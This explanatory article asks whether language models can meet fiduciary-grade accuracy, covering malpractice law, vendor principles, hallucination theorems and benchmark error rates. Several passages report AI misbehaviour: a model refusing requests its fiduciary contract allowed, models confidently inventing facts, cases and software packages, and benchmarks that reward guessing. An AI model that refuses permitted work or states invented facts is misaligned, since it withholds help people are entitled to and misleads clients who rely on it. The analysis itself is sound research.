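# Can Language Models Be Accurate Enough for Fiduciary Work, and How Could That Be Tested Fairly?

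## What does "fiduciary-grade" mean when applied to a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. These models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and lawyers, accountants, doctors and financial advisers now use them for research, drafting and review. These professionals are accountable to their clients for the advice they give, and many are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act in someone else's interest rather than their own. *Fiduciary Duty*, a glossary entry from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, gives lawyers, physicians, trustees and company directors as examples.

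"Fiduciary-grade" is a newer phrase from software vendors. It describes AI that is as accurate, traceable and open about its limits as a client could expect of a professional who owes loyalty and care. It has no agreed numerical threshold. The standard for human fiduciaries is the natural place to start, and it is lower in one respect than the phrase suggests and higher in another.

### Care, loyalty and being right

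A fiduciary owes two main duties: care, which means doing the work with the skill and diligence of a competent peer, and loyalty, which means not putting one's own interests ahead of the client's. Loyalty distinguishes fiduciaries, since many non-fiduciaries also owe care.

A lawyer can make a mistake without breaching the duty of care. In 1967 Rosemary Smith hired a lawyer, Jerome Lewis, to end her marriage to a National Guard general. Lewis told her that the general's retirement benefits were not community property, which spouses in California share, and he left them out of the case. An economist later valued the pensions at about $322,000. Smith sued Lewis for malpractice, and a jury awarded her $100,000. The California Supreme Court upheld the award in *Smith v. Lewis* in 1975. Justice Mosk, writing for the majority, said the test was whether a lawyer had used the skill, prudence and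 diligence that ordinary lawyers commonly use, not whether he had been wrong. A lawyer does not ordinarily guarantee his opinions, Mosk wrote, and "is not liable for every mistake he may make in his practice".

The case involved two sets of benefits, a state pension and a federal one. On the state pension, every standard reference work gave the same answer, and Lewis could have found it with modest effort. The federal pension was arguable, and as late as 1973 a judge published an article opposing the view the court eventually adopted. A lawyer who had researched that point and reached the wrong conclusion would have had a good defence, but Lewis had done no reasonable research on it. Mosk also recalled an earlier case about the rule against perpetuities, an intricate limit on how far into the future an owner can control property, which even careful lawyers sometimes get wrong. The California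 jury instruction in Forms Workflow's *602. Success Not Required* states the same principle more plainly: a professional is not necessarily negligent for an error that was reasonable in the circumstances.

So care depends on how someone reached an answer and on how hard the question was. A bare error rate captures neither.

The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is the main official account of both duties for investment advisers in the United States. The duty of care includes making a reasonable inquiry into the client's finances, experience and goals, and investigating the investment enough that the advice is not based on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. This is again a duty to investigate properly, so an adviser who reasonably relied on what the client said is generally not at fault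 if the client lied.

Advice must be suitable for the client as well as true. The SEC notes that buying a security on margin (with borrowed money) may be wrong for a cautious client even where buying the same security outright would be fine. The duty of loyalty also requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully. An adviser who describes a fund accurately still breaches both duties by recommending it to someone who cannot bear the risk and taking an undisclosed commission.

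Language models show something like the suitability failure. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients with varied ages, incomes, savings and time horizons, and had four OpenAI models (GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4) build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models to predict the recommended allocations from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed to the predictions. For most of the language models, self-reported risk tolerance carried 57–88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The largest GPT-5.4's recommendations depended more evenly on the different details. Web search made portfolios better diversified, but for all three GPT-5.4 models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

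Ross and Lo concede that there is no correct portfolio to compare these with. Risk tolerance should count for a good deal, so a weight of 57% is not a serious fault in itself, but a weight of 88%, with income nearly ignored, is much harder to reconcile with a duty to consider the whole client. Yet someone checking the recommendations line by line for false statements might find none.

### The Thomson Reuters standard

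Thomson Reuters puts a trademark sign on the phrase "Fiduciary-Grade AI". The company owns the legal database Westlaw and sells an AI assistant called CoCounsel to lawyers, tax advisers and auditors. On 13 May 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) published the standard as five principles. Its press release of 27 May (Thomson Reuters, 2026) lists four, with a principle about access to context merged into the first. The fullest account is the company's guide for buyers, *Fiduciary-Grade AI™*.

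The first principle requires a system to draw its substantive answers from authoritative, curated sources, not the open web, so that a professional can trace every material output to something she can look up herself. The system must also have access to the data and tools that the job needs. The second principle requires privacy and security to be part of the system's architecture. The third requires credentialed experts to help design and test the system, not just review its output. It also requires the system to detect when a task is beyond its competence and bring a person back in. The last requires a reviewable record of what the system did and relied on, good enough for a court, regulator or auditor to judge the result.

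Neither text sets a maximum share of wrong answers or names a test to measure it, although the version of 13 May mentions fields with "zero-margin-for-error" and both repeat that "almost right" is not good enough. Thomson Reuters calls each principle testable, which is partly fair, since a buyer can check whether a citation leads to the source. The guide also suggests measuring citation accuracy, review burden and first-pass acceptance, but leaves the choice of metrics and their weights to the buyer. On paper, a system could meet all four principles and still misread the statute in one answer out of five, provided that each answer linked to the statute.

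Thomson Reuters has an obvious interest in how people use the term. Its guide sorts the market into four categories, with "Fiduciary-Grade AI" at the top, and the examples it gives for that category are its own products CoCounsel, Westlaw and the tax software ONESOURCE. In *Thomson Reuters CEO Steve Hasker on the Next Generation of CoCounsel*, Ambrogi (2026) asked Hasker whether the idea sets the company apart. Hasker replied that it should be common to all legal products but currently is not.

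The principles are still reasonable. Looking things up, showing the sources and admitting doubt is roughly what the court wanted from Lewis. But the principles cover only part of what a fiduciary owes, since they include confidentiality and leave out conflicts of interest. Thomson Reuters also says that accountability "remains entirely human". "Fiduciary-grade" in this sense describes a tool that a fiduciary could responsibly use, not one that has its own duties to the client.

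### Could the system or its maker be the fiduciary?

Some scholars want to go further and place the duty on the AI system or the company behind it. The idea comes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin's 2016 proposal to treat digital service providers as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen disputed that proposal in 2019.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that a chatbot which presents itself as an attentive adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities to serve the user's interests, disclose conflicts and protect confidences. The most likely objection is that a chatbot is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson replies that ordinary tools do not simulate advisers, and that in any case the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbots. He accepts that no such duty applies to chatbots at present. He also accepts that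 fiduciaries make honest mistakes, so even this demanding proposal does not require infallibility.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on developers from the start. Developers control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, and they can change either at will. Users come to rely on the assistant over months but cannot inspect any of this. Lange argues that a developer who builds a product that invites users to rely on it has in effect undertaken to act for them, and so owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

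Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found none that accepted fiduciary duties. The terms generally leave the risk of relying on an answer with the user, through accuracy warnings, liability caps and advice to consult a professional. Paying for a better tier generally doesn't change this. Sellers of software to law firms, however, often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent in a limited role. One reason is that, since *United States v. Kovel* (1961), lawyer–client privilege can extend to an outsider who helps the lawyer as an agent. These sellers' willingness to take on that role makes the consumer terms look more like a commercial choice than a necessity.

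Greenwood and Lange disagree about whether the terms settle the matter. Greenwood argues that if the parties form no agency relationship, the default fiduciary duties never apply, and the practical remedy is to write specific duties into a contract. Lange writes that fiduciary law typically recognises an undertaking made through conduct, even where the contract disavows it. Lange also mentions a rival school that treats fiduciary duties as default contract terms, and on that view a clear disclaimer would presumably count for much more. The answer is firmer for investment advice. The SEC does not let an adviser waive the federal fiduciary duty by contract, and its interpretation expressly covers automated "robo-advisers", so a registered adviser that runs on a language model cannot disclaim the duty.

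Greenwood also tried to test loyalty directly by giving GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a written fiduciary contract and 47 scenarios. A second language model, acting as judge, passed it on 33 of 40 consumer scenarios and all 7 business ones. The more interesting failures were refusals of requests that the contract allowed. Only three scenarios tested whether vendors' payments would sway its recommendations, and it passed all three.

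### Getting true statements out of a model

Apart from loyalty, the question is whether the model's statements are correct. People sometimes call this problem "truth extraction". The term has no settled definition, but a workable one is getting correct factual statements out of a model, whether from its memory, from supplied documents or from a search. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

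A lawyer handling Rosemary Smith's pension could use a model in three ways. She could ask it whether a vested state pension is community property in California. The model would then have to recall the rule from its training, and it may have learned the rule badly or learned one that has since changed. She could instead supply the pension statements and the relevant judgment and ask what they establish. The model would then have to read them correctly and leave out nothing important, and its answer could be no better than the documents. Or she could give the model a search tool and have it research the question, in which case it would also have to find the right authorities and identify when a later case has superseded them. Lewis relied on what he thought he knew, as in the first approach, when his job required the third. The first Thomson Reuters principle also rules out unsupported recall,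 because it requires a source for every material output.

The terms "hallucination" and "abstention" apply to all three tasks. A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood, such as a reply that pensions of this type belong to the husband alone, perhaps with a citation to a case that does not exist. An abstention is a reply in which the model says that it does not know or declines to answer. After an abstention, the lawyer knows to research the question, whereas a hallucination may go straight into a court filing. Judges have already penalised lawyers for citing cases that a model invented.

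Suppose she asks 100 such questions, and the model gets 80 right, 12 wrong and abstains on 8. Its accuracy, meaning correct answers as a share of all questions asked, is 80%, and its wrong-answer share is 12%. A second model that never abstains and gets 80 right and 20 wrong has the same accuracy, but few lawyers would consider the two equally good.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the first model attached "90% sure" to 40 of its answers and 36 of those are correct, its confidence matches its record, and the lawyer can use that confidence to decide what to check first. If only 30 are correct, the model is overconfident, even though its accuracy over the whole set could still be 80%.

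### A strict reading and a professional one

"Accurate enough for fiduciary work" can mean two different things. The strict reading, implied by talk of zero margin for error, is that the model never states a falsehood. This is a peculiar standard, because a model could meet it by abstaining on every question. No finite run of correct answers could prove that a model meets it, though a single confident error would prove that it doesn't.

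On the professional reading, a model is fiduciary-grade if its errors are no more frequent or harmful than a competent professional's, its claims are traceable, and it flags its uncertainty. This reading is much closer to the standard in *Smith v. Lewis*. It also requires a human baseline, and professionals' measured error rates are not zero.

The professional reading is only a statistical approximation of the legal duty. Courts judge the particular piece of work, so a lawyer with a spotless record is still liable if he neglects to research one client's pension. Judging by error frequency alone would also overrate a model that erred as rarely as a good lawyer but on elementary points, which Mosk expected any well-informed attorney to know. That is one reason to count harm and traceability as well. Both readings also concern only whether the model's statements are true, so a model could satisfy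 either and still recommend the wrong portfolio for the client, or the one that paid its maker most.

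## Must a language model make things up?

Several theorists have argued that every language model must sometimes state falsehoods. If they are right, no model can meet the strict reading of "fiduciary-grade", and only the professional reading is worth testing. One argument is statistical and predicts roughly how often a model will be wrong early in its training, and about what. Another, from the theory of computation, covers every possible model but doesn't predict an error rate.

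### Generating a statement and checking one

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, a stage called pretraining. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the model into a helpful assistant. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) worked out what pretraining alone should produce if the training text contained no falsehoods. Real text contains many, and models learn some of them, but this assumption let the researchers show that errors would arise even from text without falsehoods.

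Their proof links two tasks, generating a statement and checking whether a statement is valid. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into valid ones and errors, with |V| valid statements and |E| errors. Now set a test. Half of it consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in the source of the training text, and half consists of errors picked at random. Any language model can sit this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as rejected otherwise. The share of the test that comes out wrong is the misclassification rate, and Theorem 1 ties it to the share of errors in what the model generates:

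error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two arises because only half the test consists of valid statements and the other half consists of errors. The model can make two kinds of mistakes on it. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's 1/(2|E|) share of the test. If the model rejects valid statements, their share of the test is half their share of the training source. A calibrated model devotes that full training share of its own output to statements it gives a probability of 1/|E| or less. Few of those statements can be valid, so nearly all of that output is errors.

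The last two terms correct for "few" and "calibrated". The first, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements per error. It is tiny for a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one, but it is 1 for a yes-or-no question, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate theorem for multiple choice.

The second term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training source. Calibration here concerns how often the model produces a statement, not the confidence it expresses to a user. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it adjusts the model to predict better. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together would improve the model's predictions.

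A single unknown birthday illustrates the formula. Suppose the date never appeared in the training data, and the model gives each date an equal probability of 1/365. Because this is just under the threshold of 1/364, the model rejects every date, including the right one, and so misclassifies the valid half of the test. The misclassification rate is 1/2 and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

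Some models never err, and the theorem must hold for them too. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) work through several examples in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, the notes of a lecture at MIT. A model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it does badly on the test because it rejects almost every true statement. The formula still holds because the model is grossly miscalibrated, with δ close to 1. A model that reproduces the training source perfectly also never errs. Its δ is zero, but the formula holds because the model passes the test almost perfectly.

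### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can directly count the facts that people ask about but the training data lacks. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample. The share of the sample that consists of items seen exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new.

Suppose the training data contain a million statements of birthdays, and 200,000 of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The "singleton rate" is then 20%. About one in five further birthday questions from the same source will concern somebody whose birthday the model never saw, and it will guess nearly all of those wrong. So a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The model may have memorised every birthday it saw once, but the share of such birthdays indicates how many others it has never seen.

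Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2026 theorem extends it to models that receive questions and may abstain. The exact lower bound on the error rate is the singleton rate minus three corrections: 2/364 for birthdays, δ, and a sampling-error term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With a million examples, the sampling term is nearly 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum falls from 20% to about 8%. With a billion, the term is half a point and the minimum is about 19%. Most of that gap comes from looseness in the proof. The theorem also describes a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses the rest, whose error rate with a million examples would be at most about 21%.

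A better training method would not help with facts of this kind. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* explains why. In the proof's model, a birthday missing from the training data is random and unrelated to anything in that data. The date could therefore just as well be drawn after training ends, and no method can learn a date that hasn't been chosen yet.

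Country capitals are different because each one appears many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is practically zero, so the minimum error rate is practically zero too, and models rarely get capitals wrong. But models can still make errors when the minimum is zero. People mention books and articles repeatedly, in CVs, catalogues and other publications, yet invented references have been one of the best-known types of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store this kind of information compared with a database. The same could be true of court judgments, so a lawyer should not assume that a model will cite a case correctly just because the case is famous.

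Experiments support the link between hallucination and rare facts. In controlled simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. In some cases this halved the hallucination rate, which is consistent with the δ term.

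### How far the bound reaches

The bound on birthdays assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others. This assumption suits birthdays but not law, because pension rules in one state resemble those in another and judgments follow earlier judgments. A model can therefore sometimes infer a legal answer it never saw, which would lower its error rate. However, errors in the training text and the many ways of phrasing a fact would raise the error rate.

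More importantly, the theorem concerns a calibrated model straight after pretraining, answering from memory. No law firm uses such a model. The bound doesn't apply to a model that looks the birthday up, and post-training changes the probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reproduces charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and clearly less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues welcome this in principle, since a model that never erred would have to be miscalibrated in their sense. They attribute the errors that survive post-training to benchmarks that reward guessing, and propose a change in scoring.

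Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, offer a more pessimistic theorem based on the 2023 framework. Even if a model gives up calibration, it will, with high probability, produce some falsehoods unless it only makes statements found in its training data.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under that assumption, a model could not infer that an unseen sum is correct, or that a rule stated for one case also applies to the next. The assumption fails in any subject with learnable patterns. Das and Srivastava themselves suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while still allowing it to generate new statements.

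### The argument that no model can escape

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the broader claim that no computable model can be free of hallucination, however good its training. They use a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

An infinite table could list all the models of some broad class, at every stage of their training, in its rows and every possible question in its columns, with each cell containing one model's answer to one question. We can then define a "truth" that contradicts the diagonal, so that the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table is therefore wrong at least once.

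The result is stronger if the correct answer to each question is chosen to differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. For example, the correct answer to question 5 differs from the answers of models 1 to 5. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and in the same way every model in the table is wrong on infinitely many questions. The same construction can make any single computable model wrong on infinitely many questions.

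The proof assumes very little about the model, only that it is a program that returns an output for every input. It assumes much more about the truth, namely that each question has exactly one correct answer and that any computable rule may determine those answers, including one designed to contradict the models in the table. The weakest step is Xu and colleagues' argument that the conclusion applies to real models because this formal world is part of the real one. The theorem shows that every model would get some possible set of facts wrong, but it gives no reason to think that California pension law is such a set.

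They also name some natural problems that no program can solve, such as deciding in every case whether one statement of formal logic follows from another. A human professional has no general method for such problems either.

The argument also does not show how often errors occur, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little insight into probabilities. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that users may very rarely ask any of the questions in an infinite set. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question from the 21st onwards is wrong on infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in a million questions.

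Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough training data of good enough quality, the probability of a hallucination can be as close to zero as one likes, even when the diagonal theorem applies. Their proof uses a program that memorises question-and-answer pairs and returns a blank for anything else. This is impractical because the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and there are more than 10^28 possible strings of just 20 letters and spaces. Still, the proof shows that the diagonal argument cannot explain why a particular model is wrong 5% of the time rather than 0.005%.

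### Declining to answer, and what it costs

A language model need not make things up if it can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates. It looks up answers in a fixed database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine.

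Xu and colleagues accept that a model which never answers never hallucinates. But they argue that a useful model must eventually answer some question outside its training data, and that the diagonal argument then applies to that answer. This again shows only that the answer is wrong in some possible world.

The database program shows that hallucination is not logically necessary, but it answers so few questions that it is nearly useless. According to *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), the substantive question is how many inputs a system can answer without making errors.

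Suppose a model is given 100 questions and can reliably estimate its chance of answering each one correctly. That chance is 98% for 50 of the questions, 90% for another 30, and 50% for the last 20. If the model answers everything, it should get about 86 right and 14 wrong. If it declines the 20 hardest, it should get about 76 right and 4 wrong. If it also declines the next 30, it should get about 49 right and 1 wrong. Each step removes correct answers as well as errors, and to be certain of making no errors, the model would have to decline all 100.

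Kalai and colleagues measured two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short and often obscure factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers was 56 points lower than o4-mini's, and its accuracy was less than 5 points lower. Most of the questions it declined were ones that o4-mini would probably have got wrong. But a user would have to research nearly two-thirds of the questions some other way, and more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini did give were wrong.

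Putting "I don't know" into the training text does not solve this by itself. A calibrated pretrained model would learn to abstain about as often as the text does, which need not match the gaps in its own knowledge. The model needs to distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, and there is some evidence that models have more information about this than they use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its tendency to start an answer with its tendency to admit ignorance.

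The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average (range 11% to 41%). Yet how strongly they leaned distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions well above chance. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small add-on to read the relevant internal signals, decisions about whether to answer became 12.2 points more accurate, and needless abstentions fell by a factor of 2.5. More accurate decisions about when to abstain can therefore reduce errors without a matching loss of answers, at least in models of this size.

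### What this means for the two readings of the standard

The diagonal argument applies only to the strict reading. If a fiduciary-grade model had to answer every question and never be wrong, the theorem would give good reason to call the standard unattainable. But no client expects this of a lawyer, who may say that a question needs research or belongs with a specialist. If the model may do the same, it could in principle satisfy the strict reading, though it might decline too many questions to be useful.

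The bound from facts seen once is relevant to the professional reading because it concerns how often errors occur and where. It suggests being especially careful when a model supplies details from memory that appear in few places, such as a minor local rule or an obscure ruling. But a competent professional would not rely on her memory for such details either, and a model that relies on its own repeats Jerome Lewis's mistake. None of these theorems sets a minimum error rate for a model that looks things up and declines to answer when it finds nothing, so only measurement can show whether such a model errs less often than a competent professional.

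## How often are current models wrong when they answer from memory?

On a large set of difficult professional questions, the highest-scoring model of late 2026 answers correctly about 79% of the time and incorrectly about 12% of the time. On ordinary programming requests, five models from earlier that year invented between 3.6% and 5% of the software packages they named. In both tests, the models answered from memory, with no search tool or documents to read.

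### How AA-Omniscience works

The first pair of figures comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: law, health, business, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The researchers picked fields where the work depends on exact facts and where people increasingly use language models.

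An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. Each question has one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. The system revised or discarded ambiguous questions. One draft question, about which case had addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, had many correct answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

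Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer. They tested each one on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set challenging. The error rates therefore come from questions that tend to be hard for models, and models would probably make fewer errors on a lawyer's everyday questions.

Before each question, the model is told to give just the answer, or to say so if it doesn't know, because that is better than getting it wrong. A second model then grades the response. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" wrong. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted.

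The grading is strict about detail. In one example from the grader's instructions, the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, and "1.5" counts as wrong. In another example, a model places the farm at issue in an Arkansas Supreme Court case in the wrong county. The two errors count equally, though a client might not care about the first and could care a great deal about the second. The grading is more lenient with hedged replies. If a model says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

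In October 2026 the company moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published from the first version, corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors, and added new ones. The grader also changed, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

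Most of the questions remain private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. The 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 scored on average only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). This is good evidence that the public questions are a fair sample. It is weaker evidence about whether developers train on them, because the questions had only just been released. If a later model scored much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would be a reason to suspect it had been trained on them.

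### From November 2025 to now

The benchmark's main measure is the net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that declines every question scores zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch announcement, reported that all but three models scored below zero, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

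Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of the 36 models, 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% correctly, but GPT-5 got roughly 49% wrong, so its net score was about −10. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43 and Gemini 4 Argon 42, still on the original version of the test. Astra answered 63% of questions correctly and about 19% incorrectly, while Argon answered 50% correctly and only about 8% incorrectly. Compared with GPT-5 less than a year earlier, Astra gave many more correct answers and well under half as many wrong ones.

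Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original because the easy questions were removed, but Argon's net score rose from 42 to 46, and its wrong answers fell from about 8% of all questions to about 2%. The revision may have removed mistakes in the benchmark. A faulty answer key or grading error could account for a large part of the apparent errors of a model that seldom guesses. The new questions may also just have suited Argon better.

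### Three ways to state one error rate

People often use the wrong denominator when they calculate error rates from AA-Omniscience. Suppose Fable 5.2 is asked 100 of the questions and gets 79 right. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gets 79 − 67 = 12 wrong. It declines or partially answers the other 9.

Those 12 wrong answers are 12% of all the questions, which is the chance that someone who asks a question from this set gets a false answer. They are about 13% of the 91 questions that Fable answered outright, which is the chance that an answer the lawyer has received is false. They are also about 57% of the 21 questions that Fable did not get right, which is how often it gave a wrong answer when it didn't give the right one. Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate.

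The same arithmetic works for other models on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports the starting figures for the two Gemini models. It also reports the net score and hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5.5, which together determine that model's accuracy.

| Model and reasoning setting | Correct | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions answered | Hallucination rate: wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
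|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 13% | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 7% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 21% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable has the best net score in the table and the worst hallucination rate. Both can be true because the hallucination rate's denominator shrinks as a model learns more. If Fable learned the answers to the 9 questions it now leaves unanswered and nothing else changed, it would have 88 right and 12 wrong. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, although no user would be worse off.

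Still, the Gemini models guess less. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives 21 fewer right answers and 7 or 8 fewer wrong ones than Fable. A lawyer's choice between them should depend on how much worse a wrong answer is for her than having to look something up.

Carbon is also a good example of the misreading. Its medium reasoning setting has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) described the model as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions" and called this an error floor for any business that uses the model. A reader would naturally conclude that about 4 answers in 100 are false.

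The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so the share of its answers that are false also depends on how many it gets right. If a model gets half the questions right, a 4.2% hallucination rate means it is wrong on 2.1% of all questions and on about 4% of those it answers. Argon is right about half the time, so its hallucination rate is close to the share of its answers that are false. At the same rate, about 14% of a model's answers would be false if it got only 20% of the questions right, and fewer than 1 in 200 would be if it got 90% right. The rate also doesn't show how often the user gets nothing useful. Argon leaves roughly half the questions without a full answer.

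Gemini 3 Pro's launch results show even more clearly that the hallucination rate cannot be a share of all questions. The model answered about 53% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. If both were shares of the same questions, they would add up to about 141%.

### Small models that seldom answer

LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 8% of the questions it didn't get right. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. On an earlier leaderboard for the original version, Artificial Analysis listed the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with size, so these models are unlikely to know much of this material. They must be declining most of the questions they can't answer, which is sensible but doesn't make them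 good sources of legal or medical facts.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a larger model than either but small for Anthropic, had the lowest hallucination rate at launch. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions it did not get right. It answered 16% of all the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly, so about 58% of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results were similar. It gave wrong answers to 25% of the questions it did not get right, and 57% of its answers were wrong.

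### A developer's own figure

Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmarks test models separately on memory, search, supplied documents and images. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on the memory test was 35% lower than that of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This improvement is large but relative. Falls from 60% to 39% and from 10% to 6.5% would both be reductions of 35%, but a client would feel very differently about them. None of the 15 models compared reached 70% on FACTS overall, so the suite is hard, although the overall score also covers abilities other than recall. A model can also lower its error rate by knowing more, without getting better at admitting ignorance. Gemini 3 Pro led on AA-Omniscience mainly because it knew more, and it still gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

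### Inventing software packages

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name, fill the package with malicious code and wait for someone to install it on a model's advice. Package names are useful for measuring hallucination because a registry lookup can usually show whether a name is real.

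For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models nearly 40,000 programming prompts each in April 2026. About half were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model wrote the rest. Churilov reused the prompts unchanged from an earlier experiment on models from 2024. They are ordinary requests for code and, unlike AA-Omniscience's questions, they were not filtered for difficulty.

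Churilov then looked up each suspect name in the live registries in November, using two methods on two consecutive days. A name counted as invented if no package with that name existed when the model produced it, even if someone registered one later.

| Model | Invented names, as a share of packages mentioned | Responses with an invented name, as a share of all responses | Responses with no usable code |
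|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% | 8.1% |
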